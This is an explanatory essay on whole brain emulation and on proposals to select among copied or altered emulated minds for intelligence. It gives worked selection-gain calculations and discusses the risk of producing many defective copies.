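# Selecting emulated minds for greater intelligence, and the risk of defective early uploads

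## What is a brain emulation, and why would anyone select among emulations?

A brain emulation is a software copy of a particular brain. It would reproduce the brain's internal causal workings closely enough to behave as that brain would, and for the same reasons. "Upload" means the same thing and appears mostly in headlines and older writing. The person or animal whose brain was copied is called the original. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain.

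Many researchers working towards emulation want to use it for neuroscience, because they could inspect an emulated brain at every point and try out treatments on it without a patient. Some writers on artificial intelligence noticed that emulation could also produce more intelligent minds. Anyone who has a piece of software can copy it, change the copy and compare the two. If the software were a mind, its owner could keep the cleverer version and discard the other. Repeating this many times might create minds well beyond any human's, along with a great many damaged ones.

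### From a brain to a program

In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute describes brain emulation in three steps: scan the brain, decode its circuitry, and generate a model that a computer can run. The model also needs a real or virtual body, since a brain can do little without senses and muscles.

The fruit fly is the best worked example. To map a male fly, a team led by the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia cut its central nervous system into 66 pieces. According to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, they imaged the surface of each piece with an electron microscope, shaved off a layer about one ten-thousandth the width of a human hair, and repeated this on each fresh surface. The process destroys the brain, and it kept seven microscopes running for about a year.

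Reconstruction turns the images into a wiring diagram called a connectome. Software traces each neuron through the stack of images and marks the synapses, the contacts where one neuron passes signals to another. People then correct the software's mistakes, which took about 44 person-years for the male fly.

A model needs more than the brain's wiring. Electron microscope images show shapes and contacts, but very little of the chemistry that sets how strongly a synapse acts or how easily a neuron fires. For this reason, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, propose recording the brain's activity while its owner is alive, before the scan. The recordings help to set the model's unknown values and later let researchers check the model. Because of physical limits, Zanichelli and colleagues do not expect anyone to record a whole mammalian brain neuron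 by neuron in the foreseeable future. Researchers building a mouse or human emulation would therefore have to infer many of its cell properties from structure, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

To run the wiring diagram as a model, researchers have to add rules for how neurons behave. Under the simplest rule in common use, a neuron accumulates input, loses some of it over time, fires when the total reaches a threshold, and then starts again from zero. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the female fly's brain this way in 2024. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that they gave every neuron the same threshold and timing. They set the strength of each connection by counting its synapses, making the count positive for excitation or negative for inhibition, and multiplying it by a single constant that they tuned by trial and error for the whole brain.

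The model is crude, but experiments can show where it is wrong. According to Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), a Russian science newspaper's account of the work, the team switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and followed the activity through several synapses to a motor neuron that unfolds the fly's proboscis. A real fly unfolds its proboscis when it touches something sweet. The model also predicted which neurons in between should take part. When the team activated those neurons with light in living flies, some predictions held and some failed.

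### Emulation and simulation

Zanichelli and colleagues take their definitions from a 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, regardless of how the simulation works internally. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the system's internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of detail. The level required is an open question. It might be whole neurons, or individual molecules and their shapes.

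Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model picks up the diarist's style and opinions and can write convincing new entries, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the diarist would recall the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it.

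Lifelike behaviour is therefore weak evidence of emulation. *The digital sphinx* (2026), by John Tuthill and three co-authors, showed this with a deliberately absurd simulated animal. They connected the wiring diagram of a roundworm to a simulated fly's body, and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor neuron activity into movements of the fly's legs. The result walked very much like a fly, but the paper reasonably calls it biologically meaningless. Selecting emulations by their test scores has a similar problem, because tests measure behaviour.

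Zanichelli and colleagues separate the two kinds of model in practice by grading them on seven scales, including the accuracy of the connections, the variety of cell types and whether synapses change with experience. A model that meets a baseline on these scales qualifies as a "minimal brain emulation". Meeting the baseline doesn't guarantee fidelity, which is the degree to which an emulation matches its original in behaviour and internal activity. A genuine emulation can therefore be defective, meaning that it runs but is impaired, in distress or importantly unlike its original because of a fault in the copying or a deliberate change. Most of the worry about selecting emulations concerns how many defective ones there would be.

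### What a software mind would allow

Selection among living people is slow because growing up takes two decades, and nobody can try the same person twice under different conditions. An emulation would be a program with a stored state, so four things that people do every day with programs would remove those limits.

An operator could copy an emulation exactly. Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, starts from the premise that emulations would be cheap to copy and that the copies would then diverge as they interacted with the world. At the moment of copying, however, the original and the copy have the same memories, skills and temperament. If the operator alters one to make a variant, then gives both the same tests enough times to average out chance, any lasting difference in their scores comes from the alteration. Identical twins, the closest equivalent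 in biology, differ from each other far more than an emulation and its new copy.

An operator could also save a copy of an emulation and restore it if a later alteration turned out badly, which no surgeon can do with a brain. Storage would not be much of an obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues allow 15 to 30 kilobytes for each neuron of a mouse, or one to two terabytes for the whole brain, about what a cheap external drive holds. At the same allowance per neuron, a human brain would need roughly 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes, which is well within the capacity of a data centre.

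An emulation's speed would depend on its hardware, which has so far been too slow to match a human brain. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay on the prospects for human emulation, reports that in 2024 a team at Fudan University in China ran a simplified model with 86 billion neurons at 1/120th of real-time speed. Five minutes of brain time would have taken ten hours. Fast enough hardware would instead run an emulation faster than a human brain. This matters for selection because nobody has a quick way to measure high ability, and the surest test is to give a mind hard problems and time to work on them. At a hundred times human speed, a hypothetical two-year trial of a variant would take about a week. But one emulation at ten times human speed needs about as much computing as ten at human speed, so an operator with limited computing power would have to choose between testing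 many variants slowly and testing a few quickly.

Lastly, an operator could pause the emulation or stop it permanently. Selection depends on this more than on the other three, because keeping the best copy usually means stopping the rest. Being stopped also looks worst from the copy's point of view.

### The technology in late 2026

Complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, exist only for small animals. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Biologists published its first connectome in 1986, and about ten complete ones now exist. Zanichelli and colleagues report that worm models have reproduced some basic behaviours in a simulated body and environment. As of their report, however, nobody had recorded more than about half of the worm's neurons at once, so even for this animal there was no full record of activity to check a model against.

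Researchers finished mapping the brain of an adult female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons, in 2024. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, *Cell*, September 2026) maps 166,691 neurons in a male. The male map includes the nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord, so a modeller can follow a signal from the sense organs to the neurons that drive the muscles. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026), from a Google group that worked on the reconstruction, describes the male map as the largest brain map so far by number of neurons.

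The team's preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male* (2025), reports many errors in this "complete" map. The software found about 312 million receiving sites, but on average roughly a fifth of its detections were false, and it missed roughly a fifth of the real sites. Only 40.1 percent of the connections, or about 125 million, have both ends on a neuron that a person has checked, and this is the number of connections Google gives for the map. The team judges these results to be as good as those for earlier connectomes or better. Where two neurons touch at dozens of points, missing a few of them changes the strength of the link but doesn't remove it. Still, an emulation built from the best existing brain map would start with many of its synapses missing.

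Nobody has shown that any model of the fly is an emulation of it. In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems announced that it had emulated a fly's brain and connected it to a simulated body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault wrote "we have not uploaded flies" about a later wave of fly demonstrations.

For larger animals, researchers have built models that cover far more of the brain than they have mapped in detail. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain in the 2025 report is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the whole brain. Yet in November 2025 a Japanese and American team announced that it had simulated the entire mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* gives the model's size as almost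 ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 brain regions. The paper on the model, by Rin Kuriyama and colleagues for that month's SC25 supercomputing conference, has nine million neurons in its title. Each neuron is divided into many compartments, and the program tracks the flow of ions along its branches. The wiring, however, comes from the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections, so the model represents mouse cortex in general and does not copy any particular mouse.

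Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as a person has, on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They used magnetic resonance imaging to divide the brain into about 20,000 blocks, with an average of more than four million neurons in each. The scans only give an estimate of how likely one block is to connect to another, so the program draws the strengths and delays of individual synapses at random. The model cannot learn because its synapses never change. The researchers kept them fixed because they thought the biological evidence was too thin to set the rules for learning across a whole brain.

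One memory-saving method shows how far this kind of simulation is from copying a person. Instead of storing its synapses, the program can regenerate them from a random seed each time a neuron fires, and they come out the same every time. This is possible only because the synapses don't change with experience. A person's synapses presumably hold much of what that person has learned, so an emulation would have to store each one.

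A lack of data now holds emulation back more than raw computing power does, although memory and the links between processors still limit large models. Images of a whole human brain at the necessary resolution would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or at least two billion one-terabyte drives. The cost of mapping brains is falling quickly, however. Asimov Press cites a 2023 estimate of 7 to 21 billion dollars just for correcting a mouse connectome by hand, and reports that newer methods might map the whole mouse brain in about five years for 100 million. Its author expects a human emulation within decades, while Januszewski and Jain write only that modelling the human brain "remains out of reach".

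### Where the idea of selection came from

The proposal to select emulations for intelligence grew out of online discussions in the mid-2010s about how a superintelligence might arise. Emulations might come before a superintelligence designed from scratch, which is what most people planning for one expected. Brains are too poorly understood for anyone to redesign them, but evolution improved them without any understanding. An operator might do the same with software brains by altering copies, testing them, keeping the best and repeating. This process, called direct selection, appealed to its proponents partly because it would start from a mind with human values. They accepted that it would probably produce many psychologically broken copies, since most changes to a working brain make it worse.

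One reply was that parents could select embryos by their genes, and the children, once grown, could be the first people emulated. Because selection would act on genes, which still have to build a mind through ordinary development, it should create few defective minds. Proponents of selecting among emulations directly agreed that this was much less risky, but expected a smaller gain from it. It would also take a generation.

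Neither side gave numbers for its case. Doing so would require estimating how much intelligence selection could add, by which route, and how many defective minds it would produce. Genetics can provide some of these numbers, and neuroscience and the small animal models can provide a few more, but estimates for human emulations still depend heavily on argument.

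## How much could be gained by choosing whom to copy?

An operator could get a more intelligent emulation by choosing carefully what to copy, without altering anyone's brain. The most important choice is which person to scan. The operator can then choose which moments of the emulation's life to save and which copies' training to keep.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes an economy built on these choices. He assumes that emulations, which he calls "ems", are cheap to copy and compete for jobs with little regulation. All the copies of one original form a "clan", and he expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, whose members would be about as elite as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. The first scans would destroy the brain, and Hanson expects them to be of people at the peak of their careers, whose copies could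 presumably start earning at once. He expects later scans to be of younger people, who learn better.

Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) gives an early version of the argument. An uploaded contract lawyer agrees to another copy whenever the copy could earn enough to find life worth living, until the extra lawyers have pushed wages down to the lowest she would accept. By then many other lawyers have lost their work, and copies of her make up a large share of the profession. Her copies spread because she is willing to be copied and to work for little, so a market like this wouldn't necessarily select for intelligence. The ems in Hanson's 2016 book are smart, but they also tend to be gritty, agreeable and conscientious, and to get up early.

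The economist Bryan Caplan objected on the website Econlib (2016) that Hanson often argues by analogy: ems are copies of people, so they will do what people usually do in the same situation. This is a fair objection to Hanson's forecasts of em marriage and religion. His forecast about clans relies less on analogy, since it follows from cheap copying, competition and the fact that some people are much better at their jobs than others.

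### The expected gain

Suppose an operator wants intelligence in particular, tests a number of candidates and scans the one with the highest score. If ability follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the expected gain over the average candidate is

gain = i × r × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of ability among the candidates, which is 15 points on the usual IQ scale. The term r is the correlation between the test score and the ability the operator wants, and it runs from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one. The selection intensity, i, is the average number of standard deviations by which the best of n candidates exceeds the mean.

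The value of i depends only on n. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (John Cook, 2026) tabulates the average gap between the highest and lowest of n draws from a bell curve, which is 3.078 standard deviations for 10 draws and 5.015 for 100. The curve is symmetrical, so i is half the gap. For larger samples, the journal article *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the formula (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which is within about 0.01 of every value of i below. The gains are in IQ points with σ = 15, and the three values of r are illustrative.

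| Candidates | i | Gain if r = 1 | Gain if r = 0.9 | Gain if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 23 | 21 | 12 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 38 | 34 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 49 | 44 | 24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 73 | 66 | 36 |

If an operator gives 1,000 people with an average IQ of 100 a very good test (r = 0.9) and scans the top scorer, the expected gain is 3.24 × 0.9 × 15, or about 44 points, for an IQ of about 144. The winner's true ability should fall within about 8 points of that figure roughly two times in three, based on the same article's formula for the spread of the top score and the error in the test.

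Each extra candidate adds less than the one before. In the r = 0.9 column, going from 10 candidates to 1,000 adds 23 points, and going from 1,000 to a million adds only 22 more. Pool size still matters, because a scan that destroys the brain will deter most people. If an operator could find a million suitable people but only one in a thousand would agree, the expected gain would fall from 66 points to 44.

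Operators would presumably not choose from a random group of people. Choosing the top scorer from a hypothetical group of 1,000 professionals, with an average IQ of 125 and a standard deviation of 10, would yield a gain of only 29 points over the group's average at r = 0.9, but that person would have an IQ of about 154. Tests are worse at telling people apart when they are all able, so r would probably be lower in such a group.

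### Why the winner disappoints

In the worked case, the winner's test score is about 149 on average, five points above their true ability. A high score comes partly from ability and partly from luck, such as questions that happened to suit the candidate, and the top scorer among 1,000 candidates has usually had both. The luck doesn't carry over to later work, so the winner's lead tends to shrink, an effect called regression to the mean. On average, the winner's real lead over the other candidates is r times their lead on the test, so at r = 0.5 half of the apparent lead disappears.

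The top scorer on a test is often not the most able candidate. Gwern calculates in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* that a test needs a correlation of about 0.91 with ability to have an even chance of picking out the best of 100 people. With a million candidates, the chance is close to zero even at a correlation of 0.95, roughly the correlation between two sittings of the SAT, the American college entrance test. The operator loses less than this might suggest, because choosing the top scorer on a test with a correlation of 0.9 still gives 90 percent of the gain from a perfect test.

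An operator can raise r by testing for longer, but only up to a point. More questions average out luck, but they don't help if the test measures the wrong thing. A test can give almost perfectly consistent scores and still be a poor predictor of who would do good research. Candidates at the peak of their careers are easier to judge, since decades of work are a better guide than an afternoon's exam. Repeated tests of the emulation itself would help too, but they can only happen after the brain is gone, when a disappointing choice is expensive.

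The last row of the table also relies on the bell curve at scores where hardly anyone has checked it. Test makers convert a person's rank in a sample into an IQ score by fitting the ranks to a normal curve. Only about one person in 2,300 should score above 150, so a sample of a few thousand includes one or two of them. An IQ of 170 therefore mostly indicates how rare a person is, and we can't tell from it how much better they think than someone at 150.

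Lifespan is easier to measure than intelligence, but its extremes are still hard to predict. Gwern simulated the oldest of ten billion people, using a standard human mortality curve with values from a Dutch population. The simulated record holders mostly died at about 112. But at least nine real women have reached 117, and Jeanne Calment lived to 122, more than three years longer than anyone else. A gap that large appeared in about 0.02 percent of the simulations. Gwern suggests that the curve may be wrong for the very old, that the Dutch values may not suit the rest of the world, or that Calment may have been an outlier. The best mind in a million could likewise be well above or well below the level the table implies.

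### Which moment to copy

People work much better at some times than at others, and an operator could exploit this once a person had been emulated. Shulman proposes saving an emulation's state regularly, finding the state in which it worked best, and starting a fresh copy from that state for each short task. The operator would delete each copy after its task, so none would work long enough to get tired or bored. For a longer job, the emulation would first study the problem. The operator would then save its state again and split the remaining work into short pieces.

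Shulman thinks that copying people at their best might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. Hanson expects copies made for a single day's work to cut costs by a factor of two or three, but notes that they lose the chance to learn from what they do. Both figures are guesses. Shulman cites research that includes a study of medical errors on very long shifts and another of rest breaks for computer workers. Such studies are good evidence that tired people do worse, but weaker evidence of how much better someone's best hour is than an ordinary rested one, which Shulman's estimate depends on.

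The selection formula also applies to choosing among saved states of one person, with σ as the variation within that person. Hanson thinks that ems could afford to save themselves every five minutes of their own time, or 192 times in a sixteen-hour day. If those states were independent, the best would be about 2.7 of that person's own standard deviations above their average. The real figure would be lower because a person's state changes little in five minutes, and the operator would have to run a copy of each state to find the best. Copying that state would produce a worker who is always at their best, but not a more intelligent one, because the original could already think that well at times.

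### Which training to give

Shulman considers experiments on education more important than saving emulations at their peak, because the gains from education can build up. The operator makes thousands or millions of copies of one emulation, teaches them in different ways and tests them all. The best copies, or the methods that worked best, become the starting point for the next round, and the operator deletes the rest. Researchers who compare teaching methods in schools need large classes to average out the differences between children, but the copies all start out the same.

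Here σ is the spread that teaching alone can produce in a single mind, and nobody knows how large it is. If σ were 3 points, a figure chosen only for illustration, one round with 1,000 copies and r = 0.9 would add about 9 points. The next round would start from there, although the spread would probably narrow as the operator used up the easy improvements. Training would also tend to raise skill at particular kinds of work, which IQ points measure badly. Hanson expects employers to want trainees who vary a lot in productivity and workers who vary little. The first preference follows from the formula, because the employer keeps only the best trainee, and a larger σ makes that trainee better.

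Unlike repeated testing, repeated training makes the copy older with every round. Hanson expects emulations to become too inflexible to compete within a few centuries of subjective time. An operator could avoid this by returning to a young saved copy and teaching it only with the methods that had worked. Shulman expects some of those methods to suit only one person's quirks and others to work on unrelated emulations.

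Hanson replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He pointed out that copies adapted to different tasks may be impossible to merge back into one mind, and that the copy with the best average across many tasks may be much worse at each of them than a specialist. Operators would therefore need a separately trained copy for each range of tasks. That is affordable if, as Hanson suggested in 1994, training an upload is like developing software, with a large upfront cost spread over many copies.

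### The ceiling

Choosing among existing people cannot produce anyone abler than the ablest of them, unless genetic selection first produces someone abler to scan. Gwern puts the expected best of ten billion people, rather more than are alive, at 6.45 standard deviations above the mean, or 97 IQ points if the bell curve held that far out. Choosing among everyone who has ever lived, at most 120 billion people by Gwern's estimate, would raise the expected best by only about five points. In the *Introduction* to The Age of Em, Hanson expects the psychology of almost all ems to stay near the range of human variation, which is consistent with this limit.

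A copy that runs faster could do things its original never could. Hanson's typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human, which gives it nearly three years of thought in a day. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of Hanson's book, concludes that an em with three years to solve a problem will always beat a human with one day. "Always" is too strong, since some problems need an experiment that takes a year, or an idea that this particular person would never have. Making many copies would also help. The review describes clans of billions or even trillions of copies, all from at most about 1,000 originals. A million copies of one mathematician could try a million approaches to a proof, but they would tend to overlook the same approaches, and Hanson expected this lack of variety to put copies at a disadvantage in creative trades. Copies could also be trained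 for longer, though nobody knows how much a capable person could learn in two centuries of good teaching.

Nobody alters a brain on this route, so the only defective emulations would be those that faults in copying would produce anyway. Bad teaching could still harm a copy, as it can harm a person, but the operator could return to an earlier save. Hanson expects this to happen to ems who become depressed or lovesick. The operator would, however, delete enormous numbers of healthy copies, in Shulman's scheme one after every short task. To get a mind that could think better than any human, and not just faster, the operator would have to change the brain itself.

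## How would selection among altered copies work?

Hanson came close to the idea of direct selection in 1994. He suggested that somebody might try to change what uploads value by combining crude changes, such as the equivalent of mind-altering drugs, with reruns from identical starting points, though he didn't recommend it. In 2010 Shulman applied the same method to productivity. An operator would alter the emulation software to imitate drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes, find the copies that worked better, and delete the failures to free computing power for more attempts.

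### The procedure

One round might go like this.

1. Save the state of a healthy, rested emulation. Every copy starts from this file, so none of them remembers an earlier test.
2. Make 1,000 copies, change each in a different way, and record every change. Leave a few dozen further copies unaltered.
3. Run all the copies in the same virtual surroundings, long enough for them to get used to their changes.
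4. Give them all the same tests. The spread of scores among the unaltered copies shows how much of a score is luck.
5. Retest the top scorers on new questions, keep the best one, and delete or store the rest.
6. Start again from the winner.

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, describes much the same selection process with thousands or even millions of copies. Some changes might cause harm only after a long time, so Sotala wants intensive tests over an extended period.

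In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon likens the brain to "spaghetti code", software too tangled to edit safely, but argues that people could still try variations on it, as evolution did. Sotala mentions a related worry, that nobody may be able to predict a mind's behavior from the rules its small parts follow. That would rule out most deliberate redesign, but an operator could still use trial and error.

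### What an operator could change

Drug effects are the easiest alterations to picture. Caffeine keeps people awake mainly by blocking the receptors for adenosine, a chemical that builds up in the brain during waking hours. If an emulation modelled those receptors, the operator could weaken them by 10 percent or by 90, and the effect would never wear off. A coarser emulation that modelled only neurons and their connections would have no receptors to block, so the operator would have to guess which neurons caffeine affects and make them fire more easily.

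To imitate surgery, the operator would cut connections or silence a region, and could undo this by restoring the saved file. Genetic changes are harder to imitate. Some genes affect how an adult neuron works, such as how soon after firing it can fire again, and the operator could change the corresponding number in the model. Many others act while the brain is growing, and an adult emulation is past that stage.

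The operator could also change the model's numbers without imitating anything in biology. They might lower the firing threshold of one type of cell, or make synapses strengthen faster with experience in the hope of quicker learning. The model would have many such numbers, and some would be poor estimates because modellers would have inferred them from the brain's structure. Some of the first successful variants might therefore only be correcting a bad estimate. Such a variant would outscore the emulation it came from, but not the person who had been scanned.

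Adding neurons is the most ambitious proposal. Sotala points out that brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species, and suggests that extra parallel computing power could act like a larger working memory, letting a mind consider more things at once. But the correlation is weak evidence that adding neurons to an adult brain would help, because the large brains in those studies grew that way, and their neurons formed their connections through development and learning. An operator would have to choose each new neuron's connections, and the emulation would then have to learn to use the new neurons.

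Hanson expects much less from selection among altered copies. In The Age of Em, he assumes that people will still understand brains too poorly to reorganise them usefully, "beyond a limited set of tweaks". For his economic forecasts, he assumes about 1,000 useful tweaks.

### A thousand variants

Like the later proponents of direct selection, Shulman expects most of these experiments to do harm, leaving emulations "cognitively impaired or mentally ill", and only some to make them more productive. Selection can still produce a gain, because the operator keeps the best variant and not the average one. The selection formula from the previous section needs one more term, h, for the average harm:

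gain = i × r × σ − h

Here σ is the standard deviation of the changes' effects on ability, and r is again the correlation between test score and ability.

Suppose, as an illustration, that changes lower ability by 10 IQ points on average, and that their effects are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8 points. With a perfect test, the best of 1,000 variants should be about 26 points (3.24 × 8) above the average variant, and so about 16 points above the original. About 890 of the 1,000 would be less able than the original, and about 270 would have lost more than 15 points, enough to take someone of average intelligence into the bottom sixth of the population.

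The table repeats the calculation for smaller spreads, with the average harm still at 10 points. The last two columns assume a test that is typically wrong by 5 points. All the inputs are invented.

| Spread | Worse than the original | More than 15 points worse | Winner's gain, perfect test | Winner's real gain, imperfect test | Winner's apparent gain, imperfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 890 | 270 | +16 | +12 | +21 |
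| 5 | 980 | 160 | +6 | +1 | +13 |
| 3 | nearly all | 50 | 0 | −5 | +9 |

With a spread of 3, even the best of 1,000 variants only matches the original. An operator who relied on the imperfect test would be worse off than if they had done nothing, because the winner appears 9 points better than the original but is really 5 points worse. Retesting the winner on new questions would usually expose the mistake, and the operator could then go back to the original.

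Whether selection works therefore depends on the ratio of the spread to the average harm. With 1,000 variants and a perfect test, selection produces a gain only if the spread is more than about 31 percent of the average harm. A million variants would lower that threshold only to about 21 percent. Nobody has measured the spread or the average harm for a human brain, so any forecast of the gain from direct selection depends on a guess about their ratio.

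The operator can partly control it, however, by choosing how large the changes are. If ability varies smoothly with the size of a change, halving every change should halve the spread but cut the average harm to about a quarter. In the bottom row of the table, the spread would then be 1.5 points and the average harm 2.5, and the best of 1,000 variants would gain about 2 points instead of nothing. But smaller changes also make the good variants harder to find. An operator whose test was off by 5 points couldn't find the best one, and would on average pick one slightly worse than the original. Bringing the error down to 1 point would take about 25 times as much testing.

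### A trial run on language models

People have run a version of this procedure on artificial neural networks, which are much simpler than brains and learn differently. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) took language models that had finished their main training and made small random changes to their weights, the numbers that set the strength of the network's connections. They scored up to several thousand variants of a model on a task, kept the best 50, and combined their answers by vote.

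Random changes almost never helped the small models, but they helped more often as the models got larger, and on some tasks most of the changes raised the score. The method achieved almost nothing on untrained networks. So the average change to a complicated trained system need not be harmful, at least when the change is small and performance is measured on a single task. This is encouraging for direct selection, but it is little evidence about whether brains tolerate change as well as these networks do.

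However, when Gan and Isola tested 500 variants on seven sets of problems in mathematics, programming, story-writing and chemistry, the changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt on others. If emulations behaved the same way, IQ tests would be a poor guide to choosing among them. A short test predicts a lot about a person because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. That pattern holds among brains that grew naturally, but nobody knows whether it would hold among deliberately altered ones. A variant that excelled at puzzles might be worse than its original at most other things, in which case the value of r measured on ordinary people would be much too high.

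Some of the gain had little to do with ability. On a set of school mathematics problems, Gan and Isola found that their method corrected the mathematics in 12.3 percent of the answers. In another 19 percent, it corrected only the form of the answer, because the unaltered model had already solved the problem but written its answer in a form that the marking program rejected.

Two later papers give more reason for caution. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search with 300 variants of each model, kept the top 20, and tested them on questions not used to choose them. On average, only about a fifth of the 20 still beat the unaltered model, and for 6 of the 18 models none did. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) kept the network's weights unchanged and gave it fixed random preferences for some output words over others. Selecting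 among these preferences produced similar gains, so better scores don't necessarily come from better thinking. The paper doesn't rule out that useful variants also exist close to a trained network.

Selecting emulations by test scores could favour exam technique over intelligence. A variant might score higher because it is calmer in exams, guesses more readily or has learned what the examiners like, and each round of selection would favour such habits again. The operator could use different tests in each round and keep some tests that are never used for selection. If scores on those tests stopped rising while the others kept climbing, the operator would know that selection was now improving exam technique. But a serious test of ability would have to include long, open-ended work, which takes time.

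### How long the testing would take

If each variant gets a two-year trial, a round with 1,000 variants takes 2,000 years of subjective time, meaning time as the emulations experience it. With enough hardware to run 1,000 emulations at human speed, the round would last two years. To finish it in less than a day, the operator would need enough hardware to run a million emulations at human speed.

Short tests could remove the worst variants first. If 900 of the 1,000 failed in the first subjective week and only the other 100 went on to the full trial, the round would take about 220 subjective years, a ninth of the original total. The worst-damaged copies would also run for the shortest time. But early screening can't catch the delayed problems that worried Sotala, such as a change that sharpens concentration for months and then causes depression. The operator can find those only by running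 the variant for about as long as its copies are meant to work.

As with repeated training, the winner would get older with every round. The operator could avoid this by applying the winner's recorded changes to the file saved at the start. This works only if the improvement came from those changes and not from something the winner learned during the trial.

Fast hardware gives the operator no head start over other emulations that run just as fast. During a trial lasting two subjective years, unaltered emulations running at the same speed would also have two years to study the results and, if they had the authority, stop the experiment.

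### Do the gains add up?

The most optimistic argument for direct selection is that each round starts from the last winner. At 16 points a round, ten rounds would add 160 points, which is too far outside the range of any IQ test to have a clear meaning. A gain that large is also unlikely, because the easy improvements would be found first. Suppose the average harm stays at 10 points while the spread starts at 8 and shrinks by a tenth each round. With a perfect test, ten rounds would then gain about 69 points, with 40 of them coming from the first three rounds and almost none from the tenth. Of the 10,000 variants, about 9,600 would be worse than the copy they were made from. In the later rounds, many of these would still be well above their human original, so a rejected variant would not always be impaired.

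Useful changes can also interfere with each other. If two changes each speed up thought by making neurons fire more easily, applying both might cause seizures. The operator can test any two changes together in a fresh copy, but 100 useful changes make 4,950 pairs, each needing its own trial. There would be far too many larger combinations to test, so the operator would probably add one change at a time and keep it only if the copy improved.

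Animal breeders combine improvements faster because animals reproduce sexually. When two good cows have different advantages, some of their descendants inherit both. This works because almost every gene in one cow has a counterpart at the same place in the other's genome, and a calf can function with either version. Brains have no such common layout at the level of single neurons and synapses.

Even small, simple brains differ considerably in their details. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* compared the wiring of two fruit flies and found that more than half of the connections did not recur, though most of these were weak. The strong, reliable ones made up only 7 to 16 percent of connections but contained 50 to 70 percent of the synapses. Flies are also an easier case than humans, because researchers can match many fly neurons by type across animals,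 whereas nobody could say which neuron in one person's cortex corresponds to a given neuron in another's.

Artificial networks have a similar problem. *Model Merging* (2026) explains that two separately trained networks may do the same job with their neurons in a different order, so averaging their weights mixes up parts that don't correspond. Networks descended from the same parent are much easier to combine. *M-Loss* (2026) argues mathematically that if each has moved only slightly from the parent, averaging their weights has about the same effect as averaging their outputs. By analogy, an operator might be able to blend two lightly altered copies of one person, but not copies of two different people. Hanson was more doubtful in 1994 and thought that merging even copies of the same mind would have to wait until people understood the brain's large-scale organisation.

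Teaching might be a way around this. Gan and Isola collected answers to training problems from the 50 best variants of a model, then trained the unaltered model on a selection of those answers. One small model's score on school mathematics problems rose from 58.8 to 74.9 percent, close to the 76.4 percent that the 50 variants achieved by voting. An operator could likewise ask the best variants to teach a fresh copy of the original. The copy could pick up their methods, but teaching cannot give it a larger working memory or a faster rate of learning.

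### Would a change help anyone else?

Shulman expects only some of the successful changes to work on unrelated emulations, as with teaching methods. More specific changes probably work on fewer emulations. The operator can weaken one type of receptor by 10 percent in any brain that has it, but a change to 50 particular synapses in one brain has no equivalent in another.

Even a change that the operator can apply to everyone may help a second person less than the first. In another invented example, half of the variation in the effects of changes comes from the change itself and half from how well it suits a particular brain. The winner in the earlier example was 26 points ahead of the average variant. On average, only 13 points of that lead would carry over to a second person, and after the average harm of 10 the gain would be 3 points instead of 16. If only a quarter of the variation came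 from the change itself, the second person would end up about 3 or 4 points worse off.

An operator could test each change on copies of several people to find those that work widely, but that would multiply the work in every round. It would take less work to choose one very able person and keep improving copies of that person alone. Shulman argues that the more specific the improvements are to one person, the greater the advantage for a large group of closely related copies, which can keep building on its own discoveries. Raising a second person to the same level would mean starting again at the first round, with another thousand variants.

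## Are brains too fragile to be improved by random changes?

There are no measurements of how random changes affect a human brain, so the case for or against direct selection rests on argument. Hanson doubts direct selection because operators would understand little of what they were changing. Others think he underestimates how much change a brain can tolerate.

### Copying without understanding

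In his 1994 essay, Hanson compared uploading to porting a program, or moving it to a different kind of computer. A programmer who knows the language a program is written in can port it without knowing how it works. Similarly, somebody who knew how each kind of neuron and synapse behaves could copy a brain without knowing how it produces thought, but they couldn't redesign it. Hanson expected people to stay much the same on the inside, whatever equipment they added on the outside. He noted that even evolution has mostly left old brain systems alone and wrapped new ones around them.

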